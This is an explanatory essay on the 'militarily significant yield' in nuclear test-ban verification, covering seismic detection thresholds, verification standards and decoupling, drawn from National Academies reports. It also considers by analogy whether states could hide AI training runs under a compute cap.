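# Militarily Significant Yield: Whether What a Nuclear Test Ban Cannot Detect Matters, and Whether the Same Reasoning Holds for AI Training Runs

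## Background: nuclear yields, the test ban and training compute

In debates about banning nuclear tests, the militarily significant yield is the smallest yield at which hidden tests would give the tester an advantage that other states would have to answer. Yield is the energy a nuclear explosion releases, given as the weight of TNT that would release as much. The idea of a significant yield comes from the gap between what the law bans and what instruments can detect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 (CTBT) bans every nuclear explosion, however small, but monitoring instruments miss the smallest ones, so a state could break the ban without anyone knowing. In 2002 and 2012, two expert committees of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, argued that a test small enough to hide would gain the cheat too little to change the strategic balance. People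 who design agreements to limit the training of AI models face a similar gap, because a small enough training run could also escape notice.

### Yields and types of weapon

Yields are usually stated in kilotons (kt). One kiloton is the energy released by 1,000 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 13 kt and the Nagasaki bomb about 20 kt, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002), hereafter "the 2002 report".

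Tests range far above and far below these figures. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped underground weapons tests at 150 kt, which the Congressional Research Service (2002) describes as ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Hydronuclear tests are at the bottom of the range. They start a nuclear chain reaction, but it releases less energy than the chemical explosive in the device. During the testing moratorium that began in 1958, the United States limited the yield of such tests to 2 kg of TNT, roughly one six-millionth of the Hiroshima yield. The Russian definition of a hydronuclear test includes yields up to 100 kg.

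The debate involves three classes of weapon, which the glossary in the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), hereafter the 2012 report, distinguishes by their source of energy. An unboosted fission weapon gets its energy from splitting heavy atomic nuclei. A boosted fission weapon adds a small amount of nuclear fusion, which causes more of the material to split and so raises the yield. A thermonuclear weapon uses a first nuclear explosion to set off a separate stage that releases energy by both fusion and fission. Much of the argument about hidden tests concerns which of these a state could develop without setting off a detectable explosion.

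### What the treaty bans, and why it is not in force

Each party to the CTBT promises not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (Centre for International Law, *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, 1996). The article sets no minimum yield, and the ban covers hydronuclear tests. It does not cover experiments that compress nuclear material without starting a chain reaction, so the nuclear powers may continue them.

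Earlier treaties were easier to verify. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but still allowed them underground, and the 1974 treaty only limited underground tests to 150 kt. The National Research Council points out that seismic stations thousands of kilometers away could easily check that limit. Under a complete ban, monitors have to look for explosions of every size.

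The CTBT cannot enter into force until 44 particular states have ratified it. They are the members of the Conference on Disarmament, the forum that negotiated the treaty, that had nuclear power or research reactors, as Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains. The treaty takes effect 180 days after the last of them ratifies. Nine are missing. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel as having signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea as having done neither. Russia ratified, then revoked its ratification in 2023. Outside that group support is wide: Tonga became the 179th state to ratify on July 7, 2026, according to CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026). (The CTBTO is the organization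 in Vienna that runs the monitoring network and prepares for the treaty's entry into force.)

In practice, most states behave as if a ban existed. There have been more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades, and North Korea is the only country to have tested this century, most recently in September 2017. That restraint has recently looked less secure. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered nuclear testing to start "on an equal basis" with other countries. The United States had not tested by late September 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Trump has also accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny.

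The treaty's network of monitoring stations already works, but states have no right to demand an on-site inspection until the treaty enters into force.

### How seismic stations register an explosion

The CTBT's monitoring network, the International Monitoring System (IMS), is planned to have 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations, 11 stations that listen for sound in the oceans, 60 that listen for very low-frequency sound in the air, and 80 that sample the air for radioactive material (CTBTO, *International Monitoring System*). Governments also use their own satellites, sensors and intelligence, which diplomats call national technical means. Seismology is the main way to detect underground explosions, the kind a cheating state would most plausibly try.

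An underground explosion pushes on the surrounding rock and sends waves through the Earth. At each station, a seismometer turns the motion of the ground into a voltage. The fastest waves, called P-waves, squeeze and stretch the rock along their direction of travel. S-waves shake it from side to side and move at about 60 percent of the speed, so they arrive later, and analysts can calculate the distance to the source from the delay. An S-wave takes 100 seconds to cover the distance a P-wave covers in 60, so a gap of 40 seconds means the P-wave traveled for 60 seconds. At 8 kilometers a second, that puts the source about 480 kilometers away. Readings from several stations narrow the source's location to an area on the map.

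After locating an event, analysts have to work out what caused it. Explosions produce P-waves efficiently, while typical earthquakes, in which rock slips sideways, produce stronger S-waves and surface waves. Analysts compare the strengths of these waves to tell the two apart. An explosion could still be chemical, since mines use several million tons of chemical explosives a year. To establish that it was nuclear, analysts generally need radioactive debris or gas, or an inspection. The CTBTO supplies the data, and the member states decide what the event was and who was responsible.

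Small explosions are hard to detect because the ground is always vibrating. CTBTO's *Seismic monitoring* names wind and ocean waves as the main sources of this background vibration, with traffic and industry adding to it. Small explosions must also be distinguished from a larger number of seismic events of similar size. With each one-unit drop in seismic magnitude, the signal is ten times weaker and, according to the National Research Council, natural and other events are about ten times more frequent. The world has roughly 21 seismic events a day above magnitude 4 and about 210 above magnitude 3. More stations and better analysis lower the detection limit, but not to zero.

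For this reason, monitors describe their reach by a detection threshold, the yield at which they would detect a test with a stated probability, usually 90 percent. They could still detect an explosion just below the threshold, though with a lower probability, so a cheat who wants to be fairly sure of escaping detection has to stay well below that yield.

### Where the two reports came from

President Clinton signed the CTBT in September 1996. Republican senators objected that it would make the US arsenal harder to modernize and that adversaries would cheat undetected, and in October 1999 the Senate vote fell well short of the two-thirds majority needed for ratification. General John Shalikashvili, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, then took on the job of finding out why the treaty had failed in the Senate and whether senators might reconsider. In April 2000 he asked the National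 Academy of Sciences to study the technical objections.

The summary of the resulting report, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, lists three questions: whether the United States could keep its own weapons safe and reliable without testing; how well monitors could detect tests, including ones a state tried to muffle; and what other countries could gain from tests that escaped detection.

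John Holdren, a Harvard specialist in science policy, chaired the eleven-member committee, which included retired directors of the Los Alamos and Sandia weapons laboratories, a retired admiral, a seismologist and several physicists. They worked quickly and signed off on a draft in December 2000. Peer review and security review then took until June 2002, and the report came out on July 31, 2002, so its evidence is older than its publication date suggests.

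The update began under the Obama administration, at the request of the Vice President's office and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Ellen Williams of the energy company BP chaired a committee of nine, supported by a separate group of seismologists. Two senior officials specifically asked for the committee's views on the possible effects of undetectable cheating. Peer review ended in March 2011, and the report appeared in 2012 after another security review. The committee had ten more years of monitoring data than the first, including data from North Korea's tests of 2006 and 2009. The two reports were not fully independent, because the physicist Richard Garwin and the geophysicist Raymond Jeanloz sat on both committees, and Paul Richards, the seismologist on the first, joined the second's seismology group.

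Both committees saw classified material, so outside readers have to take some of their reasoning on trust. Neither committee's job was to decide whether the United States should ratify the treaty. According to the preface to the 2002 report, the National Academy of Sciences did not attempt an overall "net assessment" of the treaty. Holdren (2002) explained in *Technical Issues Related to Ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* that such an assessment would need military and political judgments outside the committee's mandate.

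### The argument in outline

Stripped of its detail, the case that the reports make about hidden tests has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Monitors would very probably detect any test above a certain yield.
2. Tests below that yield would gain the tester too little to change the strategic balance.
3. A world with no ban, in which nuclear-armed states could openly test at high yields, would be worse than a ban that some states secretly broke at low yields.
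4. Therefore the ban can be worth having even though monitors will miss some violations.

The argument depends heavily on the word "certain" in the first line. The 2002 committee judged that nobody could confidently hide an underground test larger than 1 or 2 kt. If a state could gain something decisive from a series of half-kiloton tests, the argument would be in doubt even if every monitoring station worked perfectly. The argument requires the militarily significant yield to be higher than the yields a cheat could hide. Better monitoring helps to maintain that gap, while a discovery that made small tests more useful would narrow it.

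Comparing the treaty with having no ban could justify it even if hidden tests turned out to be moderately useful, since a ban that misses some tests may still be better than open testing. However, this comparison cannot show that the missed tests are harmless.

This reasoning also assumes that states obeying the ban can maintain their own weapons. If Russia or China kept its arsenal reliable by cheating while the United States let its own decay, even militarily modest tests would matter. The National Academy of Sciences committee acknowledged this and answered that the United States could maintain its existing weapons without testing. In its summary, the committee made this conditional on the weapons program having adequate money and focus.

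The claims about detection probably deserve the most confidence, because seismologists can check them against recorded explosions. Claims about what a country would gain from a small test are less certain, because they rest on the experience of weapon designers, much of it secret, and on a view of what would upset the strategic balance. Claims about how governments would behave without a ban probably deserve the least confidence, because they are political forecasts.

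### Training runs and training compute

In a training run, computers produce an AI model by feeding it a very large amount of data and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 (a million billion) operations a second for 100 days (about 8.6 million seconds) carry out roughly 8.6 × 10^25 operations. Twice as many chips would reach the same total in half the time. Training compute is a rough gauge of how capable a model may be, much as yield is a rough gauge of how much can be learned from a nuclear test.

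Suppose several states agreed to cap the compute used in any training run. The largest runs need very many chips and a great deal of electricity, which the other parties could look for. Smaller runs need less of both, so they are easier to hide. The gap would consist of runs that exceed the cap but are small enough to hide. Its upper limit is the hideable run, the largest training run a state could expect to complete without the other parties noticing. As with nuclear tests, whether the gap matters depends on what a cheating state could do with a run of that size.

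Training runs differ from nuclear tests in two ways that affect the answer. A training run sends no shock wave around the planet. Its value also depends on algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a given amount of training compute produces. As efficiency rises, a run that was too small to matter when the states signed could matter a few years later.

### The order of the steps

Someone judging whether a monitoring limit is good enough can break the argument into parts as follows, first for nuclear tests and then for training runs.

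1. Choose a standard: decide what kind of advantage would count as significant, and for whom.
2. Find what a cheat could expect to hide, allowing for deliberate efforts at evasion.
3. Find what the cheat would gain from it, given what that state can already do.
4. Compare the worst plausible case under the agreement with the worst plausible case without one.
5. Recheck when the facts change, whether through better monitoring, new techniques or evidence of an actual violation.

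The standard has to come first. Someone who already knows what monitors can detect will be tempted to call everything below that level insignificant.

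## Deciding what counts as a militarily significant violation

The CTBT bans nuclear tests of every yield, so a test violates the treaty whether or not it is militarily significant. Military significance is a standard for judging the monitoring. Someone who calls a hidden 0.1 kt test insignificant is claiming that a network can miss such tests and still be good enough. The 1974 treaty banned only tests above 150 kt. Because designers cannot predict yields exactly, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches of that limit a year would not count as violations.

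Deciding how much monitoring is enough requires a value judgement, according to *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions. The decision depends on what the instruments can do, and also on how much risk is acceptable and which violations would matter. People with different views of nuclear weapons, or of Soviet motives, therefore wanted different levels of monitoring.

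### The standards and their wording

Under the strictest standard, any violation counts. *The politics of verification*, a 1985 chapter by the physicist Allan Krass for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), calls those who hold this view the "legalistic" school. They treat a treaty as a contract. They argue that a state's conduct in small matters shows whether others can trust it in large ones, and that a cheat may use minor breaches to test whether anyone will object.

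Those worries are reasonable, but measurement error makes the standard hard to apply. In the 1980s the US government put the uncertainty of its seismic yield estimates at a "factor of 2", meaning that the true yield would lie between half and twice the estimate 95 percent of the time. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated that if a state tested 20 devices at exactly 150 kt, the legal maximum, there was a 92 percent chance that at least one would register as 225 kt or more. A monitor who treated every such reading as a breach would very probably accuse a state that had complied. Under a total ban, no network could meet the standard.

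"Adequate" verification is a looser standard. President Nixon used the phrase "adequately verifiable" in his instructions to the US delegation at SALT, the talks with the Soviet Union on limiting long-range nuclear forces. In 1977 Congress wrote "adequate verification" into the law governing the US arms control agency. The House had suggested "effective", but the Senate thought "adequate" less ambiguous. According to SIPRI, the standard required US intelligence to detect any Soviet cheating that would "pose a significant military risk or affect the strategic balance" early enough for the United States to respond effectively.

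Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, defended this standard with what he called a double bind. He argued that any cheating large enough to matter would be detected in time, so a country could hide only violations too small to matter and hardly worth the political risk. The 2002 report makes much the same argument about nuclear tests. That argument holds only if violations become visible before they become useful. This was plausible for missiles, because both sides already had so many that a meaningful secret addition would have taken an enormous effort, but it has to be shown separately for nuclear tests.

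Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman, in the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), defined adequate verification as a chance of timely discovery high enough to deter a significant violation. That chance can be much lower than the one a monitor would want for assurance. A 30 percent chance of detection might deter a government from testing, even if a monitor might want 90 percent. How much risk the government would accept depends on what it stood to gain and on the penalty for being caught.

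The Reagan administration changed the standard for verification from "adequate" to "effective". Woolf (2011) explains in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* that Reagan's officials believed the Soviet Union would break treaty provisions even where it gained no military advantage, and that appearing to tolerate this would harm the United States politically. Effective verification therefore meant detecting militarily significant violations in time to counter them, and detecting lesser ones that might call for a political response. Eugene Rostow, Reagan's first arms control agency director, added that verification should "limit the likelihood of ambiguous situations developing".

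By 1988 the two standards had largely converged. Paul Nitze, a veteran arms control negotiator, testified for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated a class of US and Soviet missiles. He told senators he had "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the United States would get some indication if the Soviet Union kept a militarily meaningful force in the field. The best-known definition of effective verification, also credited to Nitze in 1988, is that the United States would detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit. Woolf finds that in practice "effective" meant much the same as "adequate", especially when officials were urging the Senate to ratify a treaty.

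Nitze's condition that the violator be denied the benefit is harder to meet for nuclear tests than for missiles. A government can answer a secret missile deployment with a deployment of its own. After a secret test, the tester keeps what it learned even if seismologists identify the explosion within the hour. Other states may still be able to offset the weapon that results from the test. The National Academy of Sciences committee pointed out that getting from a test to a deployed weapon also depends on a state's motives, its nuclear materials and its means of delivery. Other states have time to respond if that takes years, but they may have none if the test merely confirmed that a weapon already in service would work.

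### Opposite verdicts on the same monitoring

Consider a network that detects nine out of ten tests at 1 kt and hardly any below 0.1 kt.

| Standard | Verdict on the network |
|---|---|
| Any violation counts | It fails, because a test of 0.05 kt is a violation and would probably escape. |
| Adequate | It passes if the tests it misses would not pose a significant military risk. |
| Effective, as Reagan's officials first used the word | It probably fails, because nobody can make a political response to a test that nobody noticed. |
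| Nitze's test | It passes if other states could still offset any significant gain after detecting the violation. |

The seismologists Sykes and Evernden (1982), in *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, argued that seismic networks could monitor a total ban even against extreme measures to avoid detection. *Seismic verification of underground explosions*, by contrast, says that "a verifiable CTBT is a contradiction in terms", because no technology can give absolute assurance that nobody has set off a very small explosion. Much of this disagreement is about the standard verification should meet, since one can accept both that networks can monitor explosions down to about 1 kt and that they will never catch everything.

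*Seismic verification of a comprehensive test ban*, a *Science* article from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, found that even extensive seismic networks inside the monitored country could not guarantee that every explosion would be identified. It left the question of how much risk was acceptable to political and military judgement. The Office of Technology Assessment likewise concluded that a total ban could count as adequately verifiable if its advantages outweighed the significance of any undetected testing.

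Disagreements about which standard to use often reflect disagreements about military doctrine. People who believe that nuclear weapons serve mainly to deter their use by others see little value in a marginal advantage, provided each side could still retaliate after an attack, so they tend to accept "adequate" monitoring. Those who think that even a small lead can be used to coerce an opponent want stricter monitoring. SIPRI nevertheless concluded, from almost 40 years of experience, that only the standard of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond could sustain a workable system. For a total test ban that seems right, since nobody can meet the strictest standard, but it depends heavily on what counts as "significant".

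### Turning significance into a number

Since 1958, four figures have served as dividing lines in test-ban negotiations. They had different origins, and not all of them were judgements about which tests matter.

In the summer of 1958, scientists from East and West met in Geneva to work out how a total test ban could be policed. They concluded that a network of about 180 control posts, with inspectors visiting the sites of doubtful events, would have a good chance of identifying explosions down to roughly 5 kt. Detection limits and bargaining over the size of the network largely determined the 5 kt figure. The experts' brief was technical and did not include deciding which tests would be harmless.

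American underground tests later that year produced weaker seismic signals than the experts had assumed. In February 1960 the United States proposed banning underground tests only above seismic magnitude 4.75, which its officials equated with about 20 kt. It again based the limit on monitoring, chiefly on the difficulty of telling small explosions from earthquakes. Seismologists can calculate magnitude directly from their recordings, so stating the limit as a magnitude avoided a dispute over how to convert magnitude into yield. The Soviet Union would accept the threshold if both sides also suspended smaller tests for a time, but the two governments never concluded the treaty. The 1963 treaty left out underground testing, partly because the two sides could not agree on the number of inspections.

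The 150 kt limit of 1974 probably reflected weapons needs and politics. Detection cannot explain it, since seismic stations could pick up far smaller explosions. The limit ruled out new tests of the largest warheads but let both countries keep developing others, and the Office of Technology Assessment noted that new types of warheads and bombs continued to appear.

CTBT negotiators designed the treaty's monitoring network to detect explosions of about 1 kt anywhere in the world, if nobody tried to muffle them. This engineering goal reflected what seismology could do and what governments would pay for. Banning explosions of every yield was a separate, political decision.

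On seismic grounds alone, the Office of Technology Assessment favoured starting with a threshold of 10 kt, which monitors could already verify with high confidence, while building a network meant to monitor down to 1 or 2 kt. The parties could then lower the limit as they gained experience. But the Office recognised that governments might choose a lower limit at once if they saw large political advantages and little danger in minor cheating. They might also choose a higher one, either to permit certain kinds of test or to avoid a limit just below the yields at which tests become especially valuable. Monitors cannot reliably distinguish a test slightly over a limit from one slightly under it, so a limit set there would make the most useful violations hard to identify.

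The same study argued that a given measurement error matters less at low yields. With a factor-of-2 uncertainty, readings for a 100 kt explosion would mostly fall between 50 and 200 kt, a span of 150 kt. For a 1 kt explosion, they would mostly fall between 0.5 and 2 kt, a span of 1.5 kt. The smaller span is reassuring only if a tester could achieve nothing important at 2 kt that it could not achieve at 0.5 kt, which is a question outside seismology.

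### Significant for whom, and compared with what

The 2002 National Academy of Sciences committee was asked about effects on "the security of the United States", according to its instructions as reproduced by the Acronym Institute, and that choice influences the answer. The committee was assessing a country with dominant conventional forces and a large, well-tested nuclear arsenal. It reasoned that further improvements to Russian or Chinese weapons would have limited effect on American security, because both countries could already strike the United States. It also thought India and Pakistan very unlikely to use nuclear weapons against the United States, though it worried about an arms race in South Asia.

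Hidden tests that would not threaten the United States could still be significant for other parties to the treaty. If a small hidden test taught Pakistan something useful, officials in New Delhi might consider it significant even if officials in Washington did not. Allies that rely on American protection, such as Japan and South Korea, could also reasonably set a lower threshold for significance than the United States does.

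How serious a violation looks also depends on what the treaty is compared with. Harold Brown made a similar point when a senator asked whether his wife would be satisfied to hear that he had been "adequately faithful". Brown replied that it "would depend upon the alternative offered". The 2002 committee made two comparisons. It asked how much of the benefit of a strictly obeyed treaty hidden tests would destroy, and whether the ban would still leave the United States better off than having no treaty. A hidden test can look serious on the first comparison and tolerable on the second.

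A change in policy can also shift the baseline. During the Cold War, officials often assumed that any violation giving Moscow an edge would harm American security. In 2002 the United States and Russia signed the Moscow Treaty, which limited deployed strategic warheads and had no verification provisions of its own. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told senators that the United States no longer sized its forces to match Russia's and would cut its arsenal whether or not Russia did. Woolf observes that a Russian violation would therefore have given the United States no reason to increase its own forces.

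Anyone judging whether a violation is militarily significant also has to decide whether to assess one test or a series. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) warned that small violations could add up until they changed the military balance. This is a fair objection to judging nuclear tests separately, because a designer can use the results of one test to plan the next.

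A series of tests also gives monitors more chances to detect a violation. Under the 150 kt limit, the Office of Technology Assessment put the chance of a 300 kt test registering as 150 kt or less at under 1 in 40. For two such tests in a row the chance was about 1 in 1,600, and for three about 1 in 64,000. Under a total ban, if each small test has a 90 percent chance of escaping detection, a series of five has a 59 percent chance of escaping entirely. Both calculations assume that the errors are independent, but a flaw that hides one test, such as a mistaken assumption about the local rock, may hide them all. The fair comparison is between what the tester would learn from the whole series and the chance that every test in it stays hidden.

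The people who understand the instruments are generally not the people responsible for weighing the risks. In the United States, the State Department prepares a formal assessment of verification for each treaty that the president sends to the Senate, and the Secretary of State signs it (The Foreign Service Journal, 2009). The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence gives the Senate its own assessment of the monitoring. But *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* (Ifft, 2014) describes verification as, in the end, "a judgment, made at the political level".

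Politicians may reject a standard that analysts find sensible. One proposal for ending the production of nuclear explosive material would have accepted monitoring that could miss secret production of up to 1 percent of the US stockpile each year. This standard looked conservative in military terms, since a 1 percent change would hardly upset the strategic balance. But the SIPRI chapter calculated that the undetected material would be enough for at least 1,000 weapons a year. Brown remarked that a president who called this adequate would probably end up on the front page of the *New York Times*.

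Critics of the "adequate" standard complained that officials used "insignificant" as an excuse for inaction. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued that Soviet violations had often been militarily significant, and cited a new long-range missile and the installation of missile-tracking radars. Other analysts agreed that the radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia was a clear breach, but thought it would have done little to help shoot down American missiles. This dispute was about what the radar could do, so evidence that it existed could not resolve it.

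### When the line follows the detectors

The most serious mistake at this step is to set the threshold for significance at the smallest yield the monitoring network can detect. It is then circular to argue that the network is good enough because it detects every significant test, since any network would meet that standard. People designing limits on training compute could make the same mistake.

The accuracy required under the 1974 treaty changed in a similar way. During the negotiations, American officials believed that seismic methods could measure yields to within a factor of 2, and they judged that adequate. In the 1980s the Reagan administration favored CORRTEX, an on-site method with an uncertainty factor of about 1.3, and 1.3 then became the acceptable uncertainty. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that many people believed officials had chosen this figure only because the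 new system could meet it. It concluded that monitoring capability can properly affect whether a treaty is worthwhile, but should not determine the standard for deciding that.

In that case the standard became stricter, which suggests that opponents of a treaty can misuse the standard as easily as supporters can. Supporters may call whatever escapes detection harmless, while opponents may demand slightly more than any available system can deliver and raise the demand whenever the technology improves.

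If the threshold for military significance shifts when new instruments arrive, although nobody has learned anything new about weapons or strategy, it is probably based on what the detectors can pick up. It is also a bad sign if an author can explain why monitors lose confidence at 1 kt but not what a tester could do at 2 kt that it could not do at 0.5 kt. An author with an independent standard should be able to name a yield at which missing a test would make the monitoring network unacceptable, and should stick to that yield even if the detectors turn out to be worse than expected.

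A match between the two lines does not prove that an argument is circular, because separate estimates can happen to agree. The 2002 committee was less open to the charge of circularity because it examined what states could achieve by testing in several yield ranges and without testing at all. Its estimates of the gains from testing therefore did not have to depend on what the monitors could detect, and they should stay the same whether the network can detect 0.1 kt or only 10 kt.

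## Working out which yields a cheat could expect to hide

An analyst asking what a cheat could hide needs an answer in kilotons, but seismometers record only the motion of the ground. Seismologists express the strength of the recorded waves as a magnitude and then convert the magnitude into a yield. For small explosions in hard rock, the National Research Council committee behind the 2012 report used this formula:

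magnitude = 4.45 + log(yield in kilotons)

The log of a number is the power to which 10 must be raised to give that number. The log of 1 is 0 and the log of 0.1 is −1, so a 1 kt explosion has a magnitude of 4.45 and one a tenth as large has a magnitude of 3.45. The 4.45 in the formula applies where seismic waves travel well, including all of North Korea, most of Russia and large areas of China. Where they travel poorly, as in Iran and much of Turkey, the figure is 4.05.

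An analyst can calculate the yield from the magnitude. For magnitude 3.4, subtracting 4.45 leaves −1.05, and raising 10 to that power gives a yield of about 0.09 kilotons, or 90 tons. Magnitude 3.0 gives about 35 tons. Where seismic waves travel poorly, the same two magnitudes correspond to about 220 tons and 90 tons.

Converting magnitude to yield is less precise than these figures suggest. Past tests above 1 kt fit a formula that multiplies the logarithm of the yield by 0.75, because testers buried larger devices deeper. Under that formula, magnitude 3.4 would mean about 40 tons instead of 90. The committee doubted that small tests would fit it and used the version that gives larger yields, which makes the monitors look less capable. In 2002 the National Academy of Sciences committee estimated that the material around the explosion could also make the true yield about ten times higher or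 lower than the hard-rock figure.

### The yield a cheat would choose

The main seismic stations of the IMS would detect nine out of ten explosions of magnitude 3.4 in Asia, Europe and North Africa. An explosion counts as detected if at least three stations register it, which is enough to estimate its location. Where seismic waves travel well, magnitude 3.4 corresponds to a yield of 90 tons, so a monitor would quote that as the threshold there.

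A cheat who tested at 90 tons would have only a one in ten chance of escaping detection. A government that expects severe consequences if caught would want a nine in ten chance, so the National Research Council committee also worked out the yield that would give it one. That yield corresponds to a magnitude of about 3.0. The committee's figures are for the stations working in 2007 and for fully coupled explosions, which are in close contact with the rock and produce their full seismic signal.

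| Chance of detection | Chance of escape | Yield where waves travel well | Yield where waves travel poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 10 percent | 90 tons | 220 tons |
| 10 percent | 90 percent | 35 tons | 90 tons |

To go from probably being detected to probably escaping detection, a cheat has to cut the yield to roughly a third. In a region where waves travel well, a cheat could count on escaping only below about 35 tons, and between 35 and 90 tons neither side can be confident. The monitors' threshold is therefore not a yield up to which anyone can test freely, though critics of a test ban sometimes treat it as one. The table also shows that location matters, because a 90-ton test would probably be detected in a region where waves travel well and probably missed in one where they travel less well.

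The 90 percent chance of escape rests on the committee's assumption that a cheating government would not plan a test with more than a 10 percent chance of detection. A government with less to lose might accept worse odds, and one that wants to show the world it has nuclear weapons, as North Korea did, has no reason to hide its tests.

### Hiding several tests

A cheat with a 90 percent chance of hiding one test has an 81 percent chance of hiding two and a 73 percent chance of hiding three. The 2002 committee thought most purposes of testing would require many tests.

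However, a cheat can respond by making each test smaller. To have a 90 percent chance of hiding all three, it needs about a 96.5 percent chance of hiding each one. How much smaller the tests must be depends on how steeply the chance of detection falls with yield. If that chance follows a bell curve fitted to the two rows of the table, the cheat would have to reduce each test from 35 tons to about 29, or to about 25 for a series of ten. This rough calculation suggests that repetition alone protects the ban less than the falling percentages imply.

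Repetition probably helps monitors more in other ways. When several explosions occur in the same area, seismologists can compare the recordings directly. They used the similarity between recordings of North Korea's 2006 and 2009 tests to show that the two sites were within about two and a half kilometers of each other. The National Research Council found that such comparisons are often more precise than analyzing each event separately. Each additional test is also another chance to detect something through other kinds of intelligence.

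### What muffling could add

The figures so far assume that the cheat does not try to weaken the signal. If a bomb explodes in an underground cavity, less of its energy reaches the rock as seismic waves. The decoupling factor is the true yield divided by the yield estimated from the signal. With a factor of 20, a 1 kt explosion would look like a 50-ton one. To account for decoupling, an analyst multiplies the yield a cheat could hide without a cavity by this factor.

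The difficulty is knowing which factor to use. Only two nuclear tests are known to have been decoupled:

- In 1966 the United States set off 380 tons in a salt formation. The factor was about 70, so the signal matched that of a fully coupled explosion of 5.4 tons.
- In 1976 the Soviet Union set off 8 to 10 kt, also in salt. The factor was only about 15, and stations as far away as Canada recorded the explosion.

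Nobody is known to have tried this with a nuclear explosion in hard rock. The 2012 committee assumed a factor of 20 to 40 for hard rock, based on chemical explosions of up to about 10 tons. For yields above 1 kt, it cited factors of only 10 to 20. Theoretical calculations have overestimated the effect by a factor of 1.8 to 4, and scientists do not fully understand why it weakens at higher yields.

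This uncertainty is a serious problem for the cheat. Suppose a government counts on a factor of 40 and sets off 1.4 kt, expecting a signal like that of 35 tons and a 10 percent chance of detection. If the factor turns out to be 20, the signal will match that of 70 tons, and the chance of detection rises to roughly 74 percent on the bell-curve estimate used above. A careful cheat would therefore plan around the lowest plausible factor. It would also have to allow for a higher yield than the device's designers expected.

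Apart from decoupling, the committee considered only one form of evasion credible enough to discuss seriously, and found it impractical for yields above 10 to 50 tons. Decoupling therefore sets the upper limit on the yield a cheat could hide.

### The committee's table and its warning

The 2012 committee combined the detection thresholds with the decoupling factors. Its table separates distant stations, which are more than about 1,600 kilometers from the explosion, from regional stations, which are closer. "Northern continents" below means Asia, Europe, North Africa and North America.

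| Stations and area | Chance of detection | Magnitude | Fully coupled | Decoupled in hard rock (factor 20–40) | Decoupled in salt (factor 70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional stations | 10 percent | 2.2 | 6 tons | 0.1–0.2 kt | 0.4 kt |
| Regional stations | 90 percent | 2.8 | 20 tons | 0.4–0.9 kt | 1.6 kt |
| Distant stations, northern continents | 10 percent | 3.0 | 40 tons | 0.7–1.4 kt | 2.5 kt |
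| Distant stations, northern continents | 90 percent | 3.4 | 90 tons | 1.7–3.6 kt | 6.2 kt |
| Distant stations, other regions | 10 percent | 3.4 | 90 tons | 1.8–3.6 kt | 6.2 kt |

A cheat would plan with the rows that give a 10 percent chance of detection. In those rows, regional stations cut the yield a cheat could hide in hard rock on the northern continents from around 1 kt to between 0.1 and 0.2 kt.

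Soviet testing provides historical evidence for this advantage. The Soviet Union carried out 340 underground tests at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and Western seismologists identified most of them at the time from distant recordings. After the Soviet Union broke up, archives of recordings made closer to the site became available, and seismologists then found 26 explosions they had not recognized before, most below 1 kt.

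The committee warned against reading the table as "practical realities or bottom-line capabilities". The salt column is especially misleading. It applies a factor of 70 to explosions of several kilotons, although nobody has achieved that factor even at 1 kt. Suitable salt formations are also rare, and the committee thought that intelligence agencies would probably notice the preparations. The hard-rock column relies on a factor that no nuclear test has confirmed, and such an explosion would probably leak radioactive gas.

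The table may also overstate the yields a cheat could hide, because the committee expected that better data processing, perhaps with extra stations, could make monitoring up to three times more sensitive than the table shows. An analyst can still use these figures as a cautious upper limit, but should not describe them as yields that a state has shown it can hide.

### From arithmetic to a bottom line

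In 2002 the National Academy of Sciences committee had also set its limit below the calculated yield. Monitors could detect about 100 tons, and multiplying that by 70 gave a hideable yield of 7 kt, but the committee rejected this as implausible and settled on 1 or 2 kt.

The committee reached the lower figure by judgement. It listed ten questions that would all need answers favorable to the cheat, including whether the factor of 70 would hold at higher yields, whether radioactive material would stay underground and whether everyone involved would keep the secret. If each had a 90 percent chance of going well, and the chances were independent, the plan would succeed only 35 percent of the time. The committee did not assign such probabilities, and independence is doubtful, because a state skilled enough to solve one problem would probably be better at solving the others. The argument makes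 7 kt look unlikely, but it cannot show that the true limit is 2 kt rather than, say, 3.

Even with a decoupling factor of 70, explosions of 20 and 50 kt would look like fully coupled ones of about 290 and 710 tons. Both are far above the smallest explosions the stations can detect on the northern continents, so a cheat could not expect to hide them there, contrary to what some critics had claimed.

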